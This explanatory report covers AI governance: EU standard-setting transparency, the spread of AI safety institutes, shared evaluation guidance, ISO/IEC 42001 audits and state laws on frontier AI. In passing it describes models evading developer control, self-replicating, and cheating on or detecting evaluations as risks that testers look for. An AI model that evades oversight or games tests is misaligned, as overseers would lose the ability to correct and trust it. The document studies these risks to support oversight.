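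On the dominance of large companies, the Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025, in which civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That share is hard to verify, because the Commission has no official statistics of its own and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name theirs. Headcounts also do not measure influence, since a large company can pay somebody to attend every meeting for years.

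Smaller interests hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC says ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI. The Commission admits that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

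The Commission also defended the role of industry, because writing these standards takes technical knowledge that companies have. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, since they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good argument against banning such experts but a weaker one against publishing who employs them, since disclosure would exclude nobody.

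The secrecy comes partly from CEN and CENELEC's own rules. Working documents stay within the organizations involved, and the code of conduct tells experts not to reveal who said what or whom the speaker works for. Another reason is that national bodies make money by selling standards. DIN (2026) charges from €149.80 for the German edition of EN 18286. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering only standards listed in the Official Journal, which since October should include EN 18286. In its view, drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

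The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with that at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants. She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration and judging the Commission's review of finished standards to be meaningful (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

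The decision leaves the minutes closed for now. Anyone who buys a standard can read which dangers the committee covered, but without the minutes, outsiders cannot find out which other dangers an expert raised and the group dropped, or whether it dropped them because it lacked evidence, lacked time or faced a company's objection.

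## Why did so many governments set up institutes like Britain's?

Standards committees work slowly, and by 2023 some governments wanted to find out for themselves what the newest AI models could do. Britain created a government laboratory that tests models but cannot make rules or punish anyone. Within a year the United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea and others had created or announced similar bodies.

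*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the AI safety institute as perhaps the first model of AI governance that different governments adopted in a similar form. It leaves open why the model spread, but the order of events offers some clues.

### From Bletchley to a network of ten

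In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak obtained promises from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to let the government examine their models before release. On 2 November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government announced the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. The United States announced its own institute the same month.

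Japan followed in February 2024, and Canada set aside C$50 million in April. In May, Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre, founded in 2022, as its safety institute. Two French public bodies, the computer science institute Inria and the measurement laboratory LNE, announced a joint program to evaluate AI. South Korea announced its plans the same month at the second summit, in Seoul.

More than twenty countries at that summit affirmed the institutes' role, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) note in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*. A smaller group signed the Seoul Statement, the founding document of an international network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the American think tank CSIS, found that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and listed only activities that the institutes "may" undertake together. The first members, which the United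 States confirmed in September, included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, although both had signed the statement. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

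### How alike were the institutes?

Araujo and colleagues compared the early institutes in 2024, as did *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Together they describe six bodies at that time as follows.

| Body | Main task | Power over developers | Announced money | Testing of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Testing and safety research | None | £100 million, until 2030 | Before and after release, by voluntary agreement |
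| US AI Safety Institute | Testing and guidelines | None | $10 million for 2024–25 | Before and after release, by voluntary agreement |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Test methods and possible standards | None | Unclear | Planned to use other institutes' work |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Research and testing | None | S$50 million in 2022 | Had probed a frontier model for weaknesses |
| France AI Evaluation Center | Research, innovation and new tests | None | Unclear | Planned a recurring evaluation campaign |
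| EU AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act, drafting codes | Can enforce the Act | €46.5 million to start | Evaluates general-purpose models for severe risks |

Staffing differed as much as money. In 2024 the British institute had dozens of researchers and the American one about a dozen staff. The EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit more than 100 days after the office launched. The gap has probably widened. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2026), says the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. The American body had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the think tank IFP, which estimates that even a limited version would need $26 million a year.

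Every body in the table except the EU AI Office depends on developers' cooperation. Araujo and colleagues think that having no regulatory powers helped the first three institutes stay small and avoid political fights. They also suspect that companies cooperate partly because they expect stricter rules if they refuse.

The parts of the British model that spread were mostly those a government can announce: the name, a place at the summits and a set of functions (research, standards and international cooperation, all built around testing). Money, staff and access to unreleased models spread much less. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), no other independent body has gained as much access to models before release as the British institute. The American government is catching up. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S.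 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Calling Japan's institute a case of decoupling because it has the name but not the means would be unfair, since it said openly that it would do no research and development and would build on work done elsewhere. A small institute may serve its government better by reading British results carefully than by repeating the same tests with a tenth of the staff, but its conclusions will then depend heavily on what the British institute chose to test.

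### Imitation and its rivals

The conditions for imitation under uncertainty were present. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) found most countries still gathering information and reluctant to adopt binding rules. The timing also fits imitation, since governments learning from the British institute's results would have waited for some. The United States, Japan and Canada had already committed to institutes of their own when it published its first substantial test results on 20 May 2024.

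Other governments could also have learned from the British taskforce, which showed within months that a government could hire researchers from leading AI companies. This was useful evidence that such an institute is possible, but it didn't show whether one makes anyone safer.

Some supporters pointed to what other countries were doing. In an October 2024 letter quoted by CSIS, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others urged Congress to establish the American institute in law. They began one argument by noting that "other nations around the world are establishing their own AI Safety Institutes".

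Governments also shared the problem that few officials could judge what the new models could do. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus, even among countries that regulate AI very differently, that current tests fall short. An institute without regulatory powers is a sensible first step when nobody knows which rules are needed, because it produces information and commits the government to little. This reasoning explains the focus on testing quite well, but it explains less well why governments chose bodies of the same type, often with the same name, when they could have given the work to a university or an existing regulator.

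British help is another possible cause. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that ten other countries have set up similar organizations, "often with UK assistance". Britain formed partnerships with Canada and France. Its agreement with the United States, quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), promised a common approach to testing and mentioned exchanges of staff. When staff carry methods from one institute to another, that is a case of normative isomorphism, but it is also how real learning often happens, because much of the skill of testing a model is hard to learn from a manual.

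The evidence is clearest for diplomacy. Summits gave governments a deadline for having something to announce, and Araujo and colleagues note that each of the first two brought announcements of institutes from various countries. The Centre for Future Generations says that the European Commission gave the AI Office its duties as a safety institute when the network was announced, although the office's original job was to apply the AI Act. Kenya belonged to the network without having an institute, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). Australia, also a founding member, announced its institute only on 25 November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding, according to the blog hey.paris. By then it had two years of British experience to study, so learning may have contributed to its decision.

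Governments seem to have joined the network to gain influence rather than under coercion. CSIS recommended it to American readers partly because it would give the United States a place alongside the EU AI Office, which was about to draw up codes for mostly American developers. A government without an institute would have had no obvious representative to send.

The wish to belong and to have a say probably explains the shared label and the rush of announcements in 2024 better than learning does. The common problem better explains the work itself, which is why the institutes with enough money for it tested models and the others mostly did not.

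### Losing the word "safety"

The labels soon changed. On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and emphasized national security and criminal misuse, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) recounts. Later that year the United States replaced its institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in December the network dropped "safety" from its name. The summits' titles also changed, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. *Position* attributes each change to a separate cause but identifies a common drift away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

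However, an institute's name is a weak guide to its work. The British institute kept its initials, and DSIT still describes its field as "AI safety and security research". The American institute changed more. CAISI's listed tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A March 2026 presentation by its parent agency, NIST (2026), includes American AI adoption at home and abroad and the country's competition with China among CAISI's focus areas.

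The two oldest institutes, founded in the same month for much the same purpose, have therefore diverged. CAISI also shares a network with the EU AI Office, which enforces the kind of foreign rules that CAISI is supposed to keep in check.

It is unclear how much of the American work other overseers will see. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

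### Seventeen days in 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received them, and also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

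The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph broke the news on 11 October, and the Straits Times followed with *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. They point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and that giving it that power would take legislation.

Other governments had found early access the hardest feature to copy, and a request from Washington was enough to suspend it. During the 17-day suspension, a danger that American testers missed in a new model might have reached users before anyone at the British institute could look for it. The institute now has reason to keep both the US government and the companies content. Coercive isomorphism usually arises from this kind of dependence, so British tests could gradually come to resemble American ones, though it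 is too early to tell.

### A common method for testing

The network was agreeing on technique even as the institutes' purposes diverged. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), for third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test models for businesses and governments. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers, and it assumes that the evaluator is using an existing test.

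Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They then choose a test that measures it, and check that the test is not so easy that every leading model scores near the top and that models are unlikely to have seen the questions in training. Next, they adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs at the level they want to learn about, which may be its best performance or its typical performance in use. This step is called capability elicitation.

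The guidance is most precise about how evaluators can avoid misleading themselves at this stage. Under its suggested split, an evaluator with 200 chemistry questions might explore with four, refine the instructions on about 150, and keep the remaining 46 unseen for the final score. If they refined the instructions on all 200, the score would partly measure how well the instructions suited those particular questions. The proportions are a rule of thumb, but the separation is required, and the guidance calls ignoring it one of the most common and serious mistakes.

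Evaluators should also keep full logs, record the model version and settings, compare the automatic grader with human judgments, and report how uncertain the results are. They should read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or noticed it was being tested. The guidance recommends using shared software for this, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot.

Most of the detail comes from a few members. The guidance repeatedly refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, an American document, as well as to British and Singaporean material. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the earlier consensus behind the guidance "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". The smaller institutes have contributed too. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists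 companion papers by Singapore on testing whole systems, by Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and by France on priorities when resources are short. Australia's new institute helped with the guidance, and *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents it to local evaluators.

This makes testing more uniform, which is a gain because two evaluators who follow the same steps and keep the same records can find out why their results differ. The guidance does not prescribe which dangers to test for or cover how to interpret results, so evaluators could follow it faithfully while looking for different things. It also leaves out tests of agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task. The network plans to deal with agents next.

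A shared method may still influence what evaluators look for. The July guidance itself warns that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. Its lack of a step for considering different languages and cultures may be an example. In February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network agreed that evaluators should consider these differences because safeguards may work differently from place to place. An evaluator who followed the guidance exactly could fail to notice that a safeguard works in English but not in Swahili.

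## How do auditors and certifiers spread common practices?

Few companies that use AI will ever deal with a government testing institute. More will hire an auditor, who checks a company against written criteria, or a certifier, who also issues a certificate if the company passes.

### How a profession makes its clients alike

Suppose an auditor asks a bank, a hospital and an insurer for their registers of AI risks. The hospital has none, so it hires a consultant, who adapts one she wrote for her previous client. The insurer rewrites its register to match the headings the auditor expects. A year later the bank hires one of the auditor's colleagues to run its AI compliance, and he brings the auditors' checklist with him. The three registers now look much the same, although no law required it and nobody checked which of the original registers caught the most problems.

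Auditors and certifiers spread common practices through normative isomorphism, which credentials strengthen. An exam tests the approved way of doing a job, so candidates learn that way even if they prefer another. A professional code can make it easier for an auditor to refuse when a client wants an awkward finding removed.

Professions also help create demand for their own members. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out how Britain might build a profession of AI assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and reporting the result. It cites a call by BCS, the professional body for IT, to register the people who do this work. BCS says in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". It now leads the professionalization work in the consortium that followed,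 according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS is a sensible choice because it has run certification schemes before, but its role as a certifier also makes it unlikely to conclude that AI assurance can do without certified professionals.

The people who test models, rather than company procedures, have their own common background. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Those ties do not make a test result wrong, but they may influence which tests evaluators think of first.

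### Who checks the certifiers

ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, pays a certification body such as BSI. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) sets out how those bodies can show that they are competent, consistent and reliable. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

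Accreditation bodies in turn check the certifiers, partly by sending assessors to watch them audit real clients. In September 2025 Britain's accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), had seven certifiers close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and 12 more applying. It was watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India, so one British organization was judging how companies on three continents were audited.

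UKAS also formed an AI consortium with the TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of accreditation bodies, has since joined. Consulting certifiers makes sense because they know the practical problems. But the consortium makes UKAS, which checks certifiers, a partner of their trade association, and both benefit if more companies want certificates.

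It is hard to say how many companies hold an AI certificate. The usual source for management standards is the annual ISO Survey. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives its totals for 16 standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Older standards show how widely such certificates can spread. In 2024 there were 1,474,118 for ISO 9001 on quality, 676,232 for ISO 14001 on environmental management and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. The ISO 9001 total was up 76 percent from 837,978 in 2023, probably more because of changes in reporting than new certificates.

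Credentials for individuals are less developed. The British roadmap found that some existed for AI assurance, but that their quality was hard to judge and no UKAS-accredited organization issued any of them.

### One audit, step by step

A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. A company that sells a writing assistant built on its own general-purpose model might include the assistant but leave out an experimental coding agent.

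Under the general rules for certifiers, the first audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's AI policy, its list of risks, its method for assessing impact, and its explanation of which of the standard's controls it applies. If these are in order, she returns to check whether the company follows them. She might choose three recent releases and ask for the impact assessment and approval of each. She also interviews the person responsible for handling complaints, checks training records, and asks what the company did about problems found in its own internal audit. If a release went out without approval, she records a nonconformity, which the company must correct.

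According to *ISO/IEC 42001* by the Swiss certifier SQS, its certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a full recertification at the end. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced accredited certification in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers. The surveillance audit a year later produced no findings.

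In the example, the auditor does not test the writing assistant. If the company's risk list says that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, she can ask who reached that conclusion, by what method and when, and she may object if there was no method. But a company with a careful procedure and a mistaken conclusion can still pass. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, the certifier's description of its own service, says that certification demonstrates "commitment" to safe and responsible AI, which is about as much as such an audit can support.

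An audit finds problems that a test of the model would miss. For example, a model may pass every safety test in March, and an engineer may replace it with an untested update in April. An auditor who compares release dates with test dates would notice. She would also notice if reports of misuse were going to an inbox that nobody checked.

Audits can include technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AI certification company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a service company's security and related controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Clients will presumably still prepare mainly for the scheme's tests, but a failed test is harder to explain away than a badly written policy.

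### What older certificates achieved

Some research suggests that ISO certification changes what companies do. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the surviving adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Well-run companies may have been more likely to seek certification, and matching can only partly correct for that.

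Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. ISO 14001 requires a company to know its legal duties and check whether it meets them, so certified plants may simply have found and corrected violations sooner. The law, not the standard, set the emission limits, and government inspectors could measure emissions. AI law has few equivalents so far, so the result is encouraging for existing rules but not for dangers that no rule mentions.

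Other research found the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan would predict. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed certified companies in China. How seriously these companies applied the standard in daily work depended on whether their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses. Buyers therefore could not tell from the certificate alone whether a company applied the standard seriously.

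For AI, this suggests that certificates will be worth most where customers can see poor work for themselves. A hospital that uses software to transcribe doctors' notes will notice errors and complain. Nobody is in a position to complain in the same way about a model's untested ability to help an attacker, because the eventual victims are not customers.

### Who is asking for audits

Companies buy assurance for commercial as well as legal reasons. The British technology trade association techUK reports that investors want evidence of assurance before they invest, that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. These demands put coercive pressure on companies that need investment, insurance or customers.

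The British government wants this market to grow. In its roadmap, it counted 524 companies in a sector worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 and promised £11 million for new methods of assurance. It considered certifying auditors' processes or accrediting assurance firms, but decided that the market was too immature for either. Instead, it gave the consortium a year to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need from clients. It argued, reasonably, that best practice is still emerging, and that certifying processes now could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make methods harder to update.

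Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must pay for an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the terms. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describe its internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then publishes a redacted copy. A developer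 that fails to arrange the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

This audit covers compliance with the Act, including the developer's duty to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises a biology test before each release, the auditor can confirm that staff ran it and told the right executive. The report is not required to include a judgment on whether the test would detect a dangerous model. An auditor with expertise might raise the point anyway, and the law requires auditors to have access to people who know frontier-model safety.

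It is unclear who those auditors will be. The law calls for "demonstrated competence" and work in line with generally accepted auditing standards, but Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), who run an AI assurance company, note in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that it creates no license, registry or board to discipline bad auditors. They argue that accounting firms know how to audit an organization against stated criteria but have yet to build frontier-model knowledge into that method, while evaluation labs have the technical skill and often have research relationships with the developers. The law's ban covers financial interests, so they overstate it when they say it forbids such relationships. Still, the reference to auditing standards probably favors accountants, who would bring their own habits to the work.

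Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. That risk could push a company to fix a weakness before the auditor arrives. It could also lead the company to avoid putting doubts in writing, and Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the audit.

The federal government has asked for audits without defining them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes an independent external auditor or evaluator for each developer's safety controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Desai objects that the accord does not say who qualifies or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.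 Her firm, Schellman, was among the seven certifiers close to UKAS accreditation and would probably gain from stricter entry rules. Her argument is still sound, because buyers cannot easily tell a thorough audit from a quick one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that careless firms can undercut careful ones.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

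In all these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them and decide which firm audits which developer. Participating companies would pay a fee into the system. An auditor would then have much less reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again.

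There is strong evidence that auditors' incentives matter from pollution auditing, where outsiders could check the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates. Independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution.

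The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that neutral assignment would be enough. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much, and they depended on an agreed way to measure particulates. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that there is little agreement on the key risks of AI, and that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend. If a test is poor, a second auditor who repeats it would confirm the first auditor's mistake.

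Accreditation would also make auditors more alike, since every firm would have to meet the same criteria to get work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to admit several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. A clearinghouse could provide that range of expertise by sending an accounting firm and a security laboratory to the same developer. But if firms treated the clearinghouse's minimum standards as the whole job, they would all run the same checks, even if it chose among them neutrally.

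## How did overseers settle on the same few catastrophic risks?

An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework looks for the dangers the framework names. Most frameworks name the same few: biological and chemical weapons, often with radiological and nuclear ones added; cyberattacks; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Some developers list automated AI research alongside loss of control or instead of it, because a model that could replace AI researchers might speed up progress until safeguards fell behind. The EU's GPAI Code of Practice and laws in California and New York now list much the same risks.

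### From GPT-4's testers to state law

The list of risks is older than the policies that made it standard. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers examined the model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, increased cyber risk, risks from the model's use of tools, and an ability to replicate itself. OpenAI described these dangers in an update for the Bletchley summit.

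The same year, METR proposed that developers write down in advance what they would do if tests found such abilities, including when they would halt. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that the three policies published by August 2024 all used capability thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and automated AI research.

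At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies like these, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI in France and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Minimax. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a policy. So the agreement on risks is mostly among American developers, with a few others such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

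California then wrote the practice into law in September 2025. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the bill's opening findings, lawmakers describe such frameworks as already "an industry best practice". A framework must also explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so what each company must do depends partly on what the companies agree on.

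Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York used it as one. New York's RAISE Act originally covered "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that they replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk" and its figure of more than 50 people. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also repeats California's sentence about industry best practice with one word changed.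 This is direct copying, although companies that operate in both states benefit from having one definition.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

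These conditions exclude more than the short list suggests. Suppose a gang uses a model to attack a hospital network, its own hackers choose each target and approve each step, and 60 patients die. The case seems to fall outside the definition because people supervised the attack. If a model helped with a nerve agent that killed as many people, the case would count whether or not anyone supervised the model. Suppose instead that a model working alone defrauds a million people of $2,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, but a court might well find that they did not come from a single incident.

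The EU started from a broader idea, the AI Act's "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In practice, the GPAI Code narrows this to four main risks: cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for further systemic risks specific to their models. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document for companies, includes this step. For each risk, the Code requires measurable tiers based on what the model can do.

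Some developers keep their own definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to adopt any legal definition. Anthropic addresses the legal definitions in separate compliance documents. An accident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California and New York law but would fall far short of Anthropic's definition.

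### Who covers what

The table below updates METR's December 2025 comparison for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have since published new documents. OpenAI has two rows because it now keeps two frameworks. It wrote the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for its own purposes and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet the Code and California's law.

| Framework or law | Biological or chemical weapons | Radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control or automated AI research | Other |
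|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Yes | No | No threshold of its own | Yes | |
| OpenAI, own framework (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | |
| OpenAI, legal framework (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Manipulation, discrimination |
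| Magic | Biological | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Naver | Yes | No | Not named | Yes | |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | |
| G42 | Biological | No | Yes | No | |
| Cohere | No | No | Malware | No | Discrimination, child sexual exploitation, insecure code |
| GPAI Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Without human oversight | Evading control | Serious crimes without human oversight |

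Eleven of the twelve companies list biological weapons, and eight list loss of control or automated AI research. The companies agree less about nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI says much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Anthropic's threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025 and now covers only the first two.

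Developers also disagree about manipulation, which means using a model to distort people's behavior or opinions on a large scale, for instance in an election. Google DeepMind has a threshold for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will catch influence operations better than tests beforehand. That is reasonable, since a persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether it comes from a campaign volunteer or a network of fake accounts.

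Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, disagrees with almost the whole list. Its own framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It rejects radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considers the studies behind them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". NVIDIA also lists large-scale discrimination. The other developers may address these harms elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, deals with many of them in its usage policy and keeps its framework for catastrophes.

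### How the list spread

Professional ties seem to explain most of the early agreement on these risks. METR, a small organization, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office and is a partner of the British institute, according to its website. METR's *Published company policies* provides example frameworks, labeled as illustrations rather than recommendations, and offers help to developers considering a policy. OpenAI's 2026 framework credits METR's proposal. METR has therefore advised both the companies and their European supervisor, and has also compared the resulting policies.

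For biological weapons, the thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy and in those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Magic all use much the same pair of scenarios, in which a person with basic training makes a known weapon or experts make a new one. Each company might have arrived at this pair alone, because it follows from asking what novices and experts each lack, but it is harder to believe that all four did so without reading one another's policies.

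The spread was partly deliberate. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an early supporter of these policies recalls hoping that they would help build consensus about the risks and that governments would treat voluntary practice as a "floor" for regulation. California's findings suggest that the plan worked. The plan also fits Meyer and Rowan's account, in which powerful organizations try to build their own procedures into the rules that bind them.

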